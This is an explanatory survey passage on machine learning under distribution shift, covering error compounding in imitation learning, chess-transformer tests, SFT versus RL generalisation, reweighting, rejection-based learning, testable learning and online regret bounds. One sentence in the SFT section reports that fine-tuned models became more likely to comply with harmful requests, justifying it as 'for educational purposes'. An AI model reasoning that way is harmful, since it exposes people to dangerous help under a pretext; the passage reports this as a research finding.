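Ross and colleagues also proved that the cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within five steps, u is at most 5 and the bound is 0.5. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches. Expert demonstrations alone are not enough to measure that rate, so the researchers proposed collecting the expert's answers in those situations too.

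### When the quadratic growth disappears

Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without further help from the expert. The εT² bound is still correct, and some tasks reach it, but the imitator can learn more from each demonstration than the older analysis assumed.

In the simplest case, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator chooses from a finite list of rules. A rule that would depart from the expert at some point in 10% of runs contradicts about 10% of the demonstrations, however long the runs are. So a rule that fits all n demonstrations probably departs from the expert in a share of runs of order 1/n. The older analysis treated this figure as the error rate per step and multiplied it by T². But the figure already applies to a whole run, so we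 only need to multiply it by the loss from a ruined run, which is at most T.

Foster and colleagues proved that training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, keeps the cost with probability 1 − δ below

8R log(2M/δ)/n

where M is the number of rules and R is the highest possible cost of a run. For a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14. Doubling the length of the task doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. If a run simply succeeds or fails, as with a mathematical proof, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on length at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task when they scaled the reward in this way.

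The result has three conditions:

- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost can again grow with T².
- The imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log M grows with T and the quadratic cost returns.
- The expert's rule must be one that the imitator can represent.

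Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the third condition in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. When no model in the family matches the expert exactly, ordinary training can choose a model whose error over whole sequences is about T times that of the best model, up to a maximum. If the best model has an error of 0.001 on a scale where values around 1 mean failure, the chosen model can be useless for sequences of 1,000 steps. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the researchers proved that no training loss that sums separate errors for each step can avoid it. They also proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it completely for one simple family of models.

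*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines another problem, an expert that occasionally makes mistakes, and asks how many demonstrations an imitator needs to perform as well as the expert would without them. If the expert makes a mistake with probability η at each step of a task of T steps, the number can grow like (1 − η)^(−T). For mistakes on 1% of steps and a task of 1,000 steps, that is a factor of more than 20,000. If the imitator can query the same imperfect expert about situations it reaches itself, the number grows only like a power of T.

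### Robots can drift off course faster

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, so a model trained to imitate an expert almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. This holds for any model whose action is a smooth function of the current situation, whatever algorithm trained it.

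The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations don't show which system the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but an imitator that does nothing is not copying the expert. Whatever the imitator learns, it destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors grow. In a simulation of such a system, even random actions eventually did better than all of the trained imitators.

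The result does not apply if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the area around the expert's usual path. Robots can also avoid the problem by action chunking, which means planning several actions at once and carrying them out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors over T steps can grow like 2^T without chunking, but at most like (k + 1)^(T/k) with chunks of k actions that the imitator predicts well. For 20 steps, these factors are about a million without chunking and 1,296 with chunks of five. A robot that chooses each action separately, but from an earlier observation, gets the same benefit, so making fewer decisions can't be the whole explanation.

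A robot that replans after a mistake may still not recover from it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small errors into the actions of robot policies trained by imitation. When the policies replanned from the new situation, the error often stopped growing but rarely clearly shrank. The paper recommends training robots explicitly on deviations, because ordinary imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

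### Chess positions removed from training

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár measured how much unfamiliar positions hurt a chess network's performance by removing some kinds of position from its training data. The network had 270 million parameters and was trained to predict Stockfish's best move on the ChessBench dataset. The researchers first removed every board with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every board where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards, which arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, made up 0.43% of the data.

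The researchers tested the network on about 1,000 positions of each kind and compared its moves with those of a newer version of Stockfish.

| Test positions | Kind present in training | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | Yes | 100% | 56.3% |
| Boards with extra pieces | No | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Boards with two bishops on one colour | No | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary puzzles | Yes | 100% | 70.5% |
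| Puzzles with either feature | No | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions | No | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | No | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, since it almost always made legal moves on boards unlike any in its training data. It is harder to tell from these figures whether it chose good moves.

Agreement with Stockfish is a noisy measure of move quality. On a sample of 100 ordinary boards, the newer Stockfish chose the move in the dataset only 63 times. A network that had learned its labels perfectly would therefore score around 63% on ordinary boards, so 56.3% is close to the practical limit. Nobody measured this limit for the removed boards. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, so Stockfish's choice among them may be nearly arbitrary. A network that scores 2% on the artificial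 boards could therefore still be playing many good moves.

Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move. The network's score on them fell by 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a drop that small could be due to chance. But a clearly best move is also easier for the network to find.

The removed boards, those with extra pieces, also left the player with fewer than three legal moves more often (18% of the time, compared with 3.5% for ordinary boards). This should have made them easier, because with so few options even a random choice often agrees with Stockfish.

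The study also has no control network trained on the full dataset. If such a network also scored about 30% on the removed boards, the drop would be because those boards are harder to predict. If it scored about 55%, the missing training data would explain most of the drop. Without this comparison, the fall from 56% to 30% cannot be attributed to distribution shift alone.

The results of complete games are a clearer measure than agreement. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network scored 61% of the points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. Stockfish searches for its moves and does not depend on familiar openings, so the shuffling hurt the network more than it hurt Stockfish. On the website Lichess, where many Chess960 opponents were people, the network's ratings in the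 two games were almost equal. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings.

The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. It scored 15% against a version of Stockfish made for such variants. Horde's positions and goal both differ from those in the training data, so a move that is right in standard chess can be wrong in Horde.

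### Does supervised fine-tuning generalise worse than reinforcement learning?

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by reinforcement learning (RL) or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. Since January 2025, when Chu, Zhai and colleagues published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, researchers have disputed whether SFT handles distribution shift worse than RL.

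One study trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The instructions stated the new rule in both tasks.

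| Accuracy under the new rule | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model had received some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to give its answers a stable format.

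Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They saw the same collapse and looked for its cause. In one test, the instructions told the model to use numbers for the four directions, but the game still accepted only the old words. The model did about as well as in the original game, so it was ignoring the new instructions. Every training example had contained the same instructions, so a model could ignore them without increasing its loss.

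The researchers then replaced the four direction words in each training example with random words and defined the new words in the instructions. After this change, supervised fine-tuning worked much better with new commands. To prepare the model for harder puzzles, they also gave it examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the two tasks. But the reasoning came from another model that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that supervised fine-tuning could have achieved this without reinforcement learning.

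Some failures may come from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model improved at mathematics but gained little in other areas and got worse in some. On several tests outside mathematics, its scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. After eight passes, its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

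The quality of the examples and the strength of the model also mattered. Training on a different set of mathematics solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4% and even slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics. The same good examples that helped stronger models did little for weaker ones or made them worse. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the useful steps, such as checking a result.

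In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons had given supervised fine-tuning too little data. Reinforcement learning typically generates several answers to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning often uses only one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with eight answers per problem raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse than reinforcement learning.

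Supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close to matching reinforcement learning's result. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers made the two roughly equal, perhaps because wrong answers still contain useful steps. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, much of what the supervised model learned came from reinforcement learning.

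Part of the gap may come from the format of answers more than from reasoning. In one of Hou and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected format. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own results. After training on a single task, all three of its methods that included supervised fine-tuning scored below the untrained model on a broader set of tests, while three that used only reinforcement learning scored above it.

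Reinforcement learning can fail too. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) tested a small model on using software tools. With unfamiliar tools in a familiar format, the model scored 24.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 0% after reinforcement learning. When the format was also new, it scored 0% after supervised fine-tuning and 24.75% after reinforcement learning. Without either kind of training, the model scored higher in both cases, at 31.6% and 26%.

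For robots, the evidence still favours reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites success rates in unfamiliar situations of about 75% after reinforcement learning and 55% after supervised fine-tuning. The rates in familiar situations were 94% and 78%, so most of the advantage existed without distribution shift. In the paper's own repeat of the training, supervised fine-tuning did better than in the original study but remained clearly behind.

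Fine-tuning can also harm abilities that the new data do not cover. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning damaged models' earlier skills more than reinforcement learning did, even when both methods taught the new task about equally well. The damage depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that stay close. In Ren and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the models reasoned better in many areas but became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their written reasoning justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

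## Can performance be guaranteed when the data change?

When the data change, performance can be guaranteed only if something limits the change or the system may refuse to answer. If an engineer has labelled training data and perhaps some unlabelled deployment inputs, but no deployment labels, every available guarantee requires more data, an assumption that the engineer can't confirm from the existing data, or a system that sometimes refuses to answer.

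### Reweighting the training examples

An engineer who knows how often each input occurs in deployment can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the frequency of its input in deployment divided by its frequency in training. In the earlier snow example, each snowy image counts 400 times and every other image about 0.8 times. The average weighted loss then equals the deployment risk.

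Reweighting the training examples is exact only if the weights are correct, the correct answer for each input stays the same, and every deployment input can also occur in training. For example, if snow never occurs in training, there are no snowy examples to reweight.

Weights matter most when the model family is too simple. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the frequency ratio is then the best weight for large samples. For example, suppose the correct answer to x is x², the family contains only straight lines, and the inputs are 0, 1 and 2. If the training data are almost entirely 0s and 1s, the best line is close to y = x, which gives 2 instead of 4 for the input 2. If deployment consists only of 1s and 2s, reweighting selects y = 3x − 2, which is right for both.

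If the family contains the correct rule, weights are usually unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor, even when the frequency ratios are unbounded. However, *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that if the family doesn't contain the correct rule, unweighted training can produce a model far from the best one for deployment.

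Large weights make the estimated risk unreliable. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived a bound whose main term depends on the average squared weight. In the snow example this average is about 81, so a million reweighted examples estimate the risk only about as reliably as 12,400 examples from the deployment distribution.

If the average squared weight is infinite, reweighting can fail completely. Suppose training and deployment inputs both follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in deployment. A few training examples lie unusually far from zero, and their weights grow almost as fast as the sample size, so they dominate the result however large the sample is. Cortes and colleagues also ran a two-dimensional test in which the training inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the deployment inputs. The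 error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times the spread, where the average squared weight is finite, learning succeeded.

Neural networks pose another problem, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss under any weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affected networks early in training, but the effect faded once the networks could separate the training examples. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but the engineer then has to guess which strength gives the right correction. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on artificial data and small photographs and reported the same fading.

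### A bound with a term nobody can check

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that needs no frequency ratios and allows the correct answers to change. For every predictor h in a family,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ

Both errors are error rates over the whole distribution, not over a sample. D is a distance between the training inputs and the deployment inputs. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of predictors in the family, between how often the pair disagrees in training and how often it disagrees in deployment. λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that a single predictor in the family can achieve.

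The proof compares h with that best joint predictor, h*:

1. If h is wrong on a deployment input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most the deployment error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree in deployment at most D more often than in training.
3. If they disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement in training is therefore at most the sum of their training errors.

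Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

In the snow example, the system is wrong on all snow and right on everything else. Its training error is 0.05%, and D is at most 20% − 0.05% = 19.95%. If the family also contains a perfect predictor, λ is zero and the bound is 20%, which equals the error rate in use. The bound also works if snow never occurs in training, which makes the frequency ratio infinite.

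Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs alone by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The classifier must be a rule that marks the inputs on which two predictors in the family disagree. If the best such classifier mislabels 45% of the training inputs and 45% of the deployment inputs, D is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most families, so engineers use approximations. A poor approximation underestimates D, which makes the bound too optimistic.

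No such estimate exists for λ, because λ depends on the correct answers in deployment. Suppose a tax adviser's clients ask the same questions as before, but a new law has changed the answers to 30% of them. Training error and D can both be zero while λ is at least 30%, and no one could detect this from unlabelled questions.

Even when every term is known, the bound may be a poor predictor of how real systems perform. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) cites an empirical study in which Vedantam and colleagues concluded that the theory is of little use for predicting how well models generalise in practice.

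### Why both conditions are necessary

A better learning algorithm can't avoid the two extra terms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that neither a small D nor a small λ is enough on its own. Their theorems apply to every learning algorithm that has labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, even if the correct answer to each input never changes.

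Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The training data are all odd and labeled "no", and the deployment data are all even. The family consists of thresholds, which output "yes" below some number and "no" above it. Two thresholds differ on the numbers between them, and any such range contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so D is at most 0.2%.

The even numbers might all have the answer "no" or all have the answer "yes". The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it must output the same predictor. If this predictor is wrong on a share s of the even numbers in one case, it is wrong on 1 − s in the other, so at least one error rate is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number occurs in both training and deployment.

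A similar pair of cases shows why reweighting can do harm. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold in training is 0.7, so an unweighted learner predicts "no" for every deployment input. A reweighted learner uses only the examples above 0.9 and predicts "yes".

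| Correct answer in deployment | Error without reweighting | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", as in training | 100% | 0% |
| "No", unlike in training | 0% | 100% |

The second row violates the covariate-shift assumption, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues made the example satisfy it by again using different numbers in training and deployment. An engineer without deployment labels can't tell which row applies.

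Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

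A learner that may refuse to answer can avoid the impossibility results. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a form of learning with rejection that researchers call PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it outputs a predictor together with a set of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

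- It gives a wrong answer to at most a share ε of deployment inputs.
- It refuses at most a share ε of new inputs from the training distribution.

Without the second condition, a system could meet the first by refusing everything. The correct rule must belong to a known family, but Q can be any distribution, including one an adversary has chosen.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open.

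1. Train a predictor h that fits all the training examples.
2. Search the family for another rule that also fits all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs that the system still accepts.
3. If there is such a rule, refuse every input on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.
4. If there is no such rule, stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The correct rule also fits the training examples, so when the search stops, h disagrees with the correct rule on at most a share ε of the deployment sample. Because every rule in the search agrees with h on all the training examples, the system will rarely refuse new inputs like them.

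In the earlier example with yellow lines and red gems, a rule about colour and a rule about shape both fit the training data. Both rules give the same label to new yellow lines, so the system answers those, but it declines to answer on red lines and yellow gems because the rules give them different labels.

The guarantee does not limit how often the system refuses in deployment. It may refuse every input if they all come from outside the training distribution. But if no input is more than 400 times as common in deployment as in training, a refusal rate of 0.01% in training can rise to at most 4% in deployment.

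*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the unlabelled deployment inputs are provably necessary. It gives an error rate of roughly √(V/n), compared with V/n without distribution shift, where V is the VC dimension of the family and n is the number of examples.

The main obstacle is computing time, because step 2 requires searching the whole family. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this for every training distribution, even for some very simple families. Later methods therefore assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) first fits a polynomial to the training data, then compares training and deployment inputs to decide which ones to accept. Its bound on wrong answers holds even when no rule in the family is perfect, but the bound grows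 with the errors of the best joint predictor.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends rejection to systems that learn by imitating an expert's actions. If its surroundings respond differently than they did in the demonstrations, such a system can stop acting instead of continuing into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

### Certifying or declining a whole dataset

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed letting the learner refuse the whole task rather than individual inputs. The learner examines a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, then either outputs a predictor for all deployment inputs or declines. If it outputs a predictor, the error in deployment must be at most ε with high probability. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it must output a predictor with high probability.

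Their most general procedure compares moments, which are averages of products of features.

1. Choose a degree k, and compute the average of every product of up to k features over the deployment inputs.
2. Compare these averages with those of the training distribution. If any of them differ noticeably, decline.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the labelled training examples, and answer "yes" wherever it is positive.

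The procedure works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the deployment inputs.

A yes-or-no rule is usually not a low-degree polynomial. The proof therefore also requires two low-degree polynomials, one never above the rule and the other never below it, even on inputs that never occur in training. The average squared gap between them must be small in training, and matching moments keep it small in deployment.

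The test ignores changes that can't affect the result. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 at random in training, but in deployment the third always equals the product of the first two. Half of the possible inputs then never occur, but the average of every feature and of every product of two different features is still zero. The average squared difference between any two linear functions is therefore unchanged. If the first two features were always equal instead, the average of their product would be 1, not 0, and the procedure would decline.

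For straight-line boundaries, Klivans and colleagues found a faster method. The training data narrow the boundary down to a small range of positions, which all give the same answer for inputs far enough from the boundary. The learner counts how many deployment inputs fall in the region where they could disagree, and declines if there are too many. This is efficient when the boundary passes through the origin. For other boundaries, the learner also has to compare moments.

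### How far the certificates reach

Early results covered only yes-or-no classification. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict numbers. In the table, d is the number of features, and O and Ω leave out constant factors.

| Model class | Training inputs | Computing time |
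|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary through the origin | Standardised, with a single-peaked distribution such as a bell curve | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any straight boundary that fits perfectly | Bell curve | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| One hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) neurons | Bounded, without extreme concentrations | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
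| A single ReLU neuron | Bounded, without extreme concentrations | Polynomial in d, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Any convex region | Bell curve | At least 2^Ω(d) |

For a single ReLU neuron, halving the permitted error squares the last factor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also covered deeper networks, which are still far simpler than a language model. The computing time rises steeply with depth, and they assume that the depth and the size of the parameters stay within fixed limits. They make no assumptions about the deployment inputs, but they proved that some limit on the size of the deployment answers is necessary.

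The last row shows that certification can be much harder than ordinary learning. Without distribution shift, algorithms can learn convex regions to a fixed accuracy in roughly 2^√d time. With 100 features (d = 100), ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and certified learning takes about 10³⁰, ignoring constants.

The certificate also depends on λ when no rule in the family is perfect for both distributions. Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and prove that no procedure can avoid the dependence on λ. The error on an accepted dataset is therefore nearly the best possible only if λ is small, which is still an assumption. In November 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* proposed a different standard for judging the error.

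The learner may also decline a harmless change, because it only has to accept when the inputs have not changed at all. Refusing single inputs seems more useful, and Klivans and colleagues showed that any method that can do this can be turned into one that accepts or declines whole datasets. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the two models of learning are equivalent, so accepting or declining whole datasets is not fundamentally easier in general.

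### Training for the worst distribution

An engineer who doesn't know the deployment distribution can choose a set of possible ones and train for the worst of them. Suppose one predictor has error rates of 1% in one region and 9% in another, while a second has 4% in both. The first is better if 90% of cases come from the first region, but its error rate can reach 9% if the mixture changes, while the second's stays at 4%. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the regions in the set.

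Loukas and colleagues consider a much larger set of distributions, all those that spread widely enough over a known domain. They measure spread by entropy, and γ is the most that a distribution's entropy may fall below that of the uniform distribution, in which every input is equally likely. For example, the entropy of a distribution that is uniform over half of the domain falls short by ln 2, or about 0.69.

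They proved that the uniform distribution is the best one to train on if the learner can reach the same error rate r on any training distribution. With a skewed training distribution, a low error rate can hide failures across a large part of the domain where training examples are rare. With a uniform one, the failures can cover at most a share r of the domain. The error rate on any distribution in the set is then at most

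(γ + ln 2) / ln(1/r)

With γ = 0.69 and r = 0.0001, the bound is about 15%. It can be so much higher than r because deployment may concentrate on the inputs where the predictor fails. For example, if r is 0.1%, a distribution that is uniform over a thousandth of the domain could contain only inputs that the predictor gets wrong. As γ grows without limit, the set comes to include distributions concentrated around a single input, and no learner can guarantee good performance on all of these without seeing every input and its answer.

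The theorem does not account for finite samples or the model's design, and it is less relevant when unlabelled deployment inputs are available. It also assumes that the engineer can sample the domain evenly. If the engineer cannot, Loukas and colleagues suggest reweighting the examples towards a uniform distribution, with a cap on the weights. The cap limits the damage from very large weights but leaves part of the imbalance.

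They also bound the error of a fine-tuned model by its training error plus twice its distance from the original model, and they use this bound to argue for small changes. But the bound assumes that the original model, averaged over its random variation, gives every possible answer with equal probability. A fine-tuned model close to that original model still has a high training error, so the bound never falls below the error rate of random guessing.

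### Learning how distributions vary

A system can learn from labelled data from many related distributions how the correct answers change from one distribution to the next. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues studied how to classify blood cells, whose distribution differs slightly from patient to patient. Their predictor takes as input both the cell to classify and the patient's whole unlabelled sample.

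The method is provably consistent if the patients, including new ones, are a random sample from one population. As the number of patients and the number of cells per patient grow, its average risk approaches the lowest that any predictor with the same information can have. If the distribution of a patient's cells fully determines how to label them, this limit is the Bayes risk for each new patient, even without labels from that patient.

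The earlier epidemic example shows how this can work. About 6% of patients have the symptom when 1% have the disease, and 22% have the symptom when 20% have the disease. A predictor that is given the symptom's frequency can therefore switch from always predicting "no disease" to basing its prediction on the symptom. But the guarantee fails if a new hospital or machine comes from outside the population that supplied the training distributions.

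### Following a slow change

If the inputs change gradually, a model can sometimes adapt by training on its own predictions. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this by training a model to predict students' gender from American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973. The model first trained on 2,000 labelled photographs from before about 1935. It then labelled a group of slightly later photographs, trained on those labels, and repeated this through 14,000 unlabelled photographs up to the final period.

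| Method | Accuracy on photographs from 1969 to 1973 |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% |
| Self-training directly on the final period | 77% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% |
| Gradual self-training without regularisation | 77% |

The original model scored 98% on new photographs from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Regularisation, which here includes limiting the size of the parameters, is essential even with unlimited data. A model's predictions already match the labels it generates, so without such a limit, training can leave those predictions unchanged. On handwritten digits that slowly rotated, accuracy fell from 88% to 46% without regularisation.

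Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss of linear classifiers. It requires that each input move only a short distance per step, that the proportions of the labels stay the same, and that some linear classifier work well at every step. The bound at least doubles with each step, and an initial loss of 1% can give a bound of 64% after five steps. They constructed cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially, though more slowly than the bound, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The loss stays at zero if it starts at zero, the classes remain clearly separated and unlabelled data are unlimited.

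A slow change in how often a type of image appears does not count as gradual in this sense. If snowy images rise from 0% to 20% of cases over several years, the first one differs from the snow-free images as much as the last one does. In experiments where new images slowly replaced old ones, gradual self-training did not help.

### Changes that leave the inputs the same

No method here can detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. In the tax example, the questions have the same distribution before and after the new law, so all of these methods return a predictor that follows the old law. A test that compares moments finds no difference, and the rules of testable learning require it to accept. Learning with rejection must answer nearly all of the questions, because it may refuse only a small share of inputs from the training distribution. Reweighting gives every example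 a weight of 1, because the two distributions match.

None of them guarantees both an answer to every input and an error close to the Bayes risk when the data change arbitrarily. The example of the odd and even numbers shows that no learner without deployment labels can guarantee this, however much data or computing time it has.

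## Does continued training on new data restore the guarantee?

Continued training restores a weaker guarantee. If a system keeps receiving correct answers and learning from them, its average loss can approach that of the best fixed predictor for the whole sequence, even if the data change arbitrarily. But the proofs mostly cover convex losses, not ordinary neural networks, and a low average loss doesn't rule out a single mistake that does irreparable damage.

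### Learning without a fixed distribution

In each round of online learning, the learner makes a decision, sees the loss and updates its parameters. The losses need not come from a single distribution, and an adversary may even choose each one in response to the learner's earlier decisions.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) gives the standard definition of regret after T rounds:

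regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(x)

Here xₜ is the learner's parameter setting in round t, and fₜ(x) is the loss that setting x would have had in that round. The minimum is over all fixed settings x, so the learner is compared with the best single setting in hindsight.

The simplest method is online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves its parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss, and returns to the nearest permitted setting if the step goes too far. For convex losses, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* bounds the regret by

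(3/2) G D √T

where G is the steepest slope any loss can have and D is the largest distance between two permitted settings.

Suppose 10,000 clients ask a tax adviser's software what share of an expense they can deduct, and the loss is the distance between its answer and the correct share. The correct share is 0 for the first 5,000 clients, then a new law raises it to 1. Software that learned the old law and never updates has a loss of 1 on each of the remaining 5,000 clients, for a total loss of 5,000. An online learner with a step size of 0.01 raises its answer by 0.01 after each client, so it reaches the new answer within 100 clients, and its total loss is only about 50.

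If the rounds are independent examples from one distribution, the bound also guarantees that the average of the learner's parameter settings has an expected risk within 3GD/(2√T) of the lowest in the family.

### Why regret grows only like √T

*Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) reviews the proof for squared-error losses. The idea is that whenever the learner does much worse than the best fixed setting, x*, its next step brings it closer to x*. Let gₜ be the gradient in round t and η the step size.

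1. Because the loss is convex, the learner's extra loss in round t is at most gₜ·(xₜ − x*), the slope along the line from x* to xₜ multiplied by the distance between them.
2. The step lowers the squared distance to x* by at least 2η gₜ·(xₜ − x*) − η²G². Returning to a permitted setting can't increase this distance.
3. Adding up all the rounds gives a total regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, because the squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero.
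4. With η = D/(G√T), the two terms are equal and the bound is GD√T. If the learner doesn't know T in advance, it can use steps that shrink over time, which gives the slightly larger constant of 3/2.

No method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √T for all convex losses. Suppose fair coin flips decide whether the correct answer is 0 or 1 in each of 10,000 rounds. Every learner has an expected loss of 5,000. But one answer comes up more often by chance, and someone who knew which one could always give it and lose only about 4,960 on average. The expected regret is therefore about 40 whatever the learner does. If every loss curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, regret can grow much more slowly, like log T.

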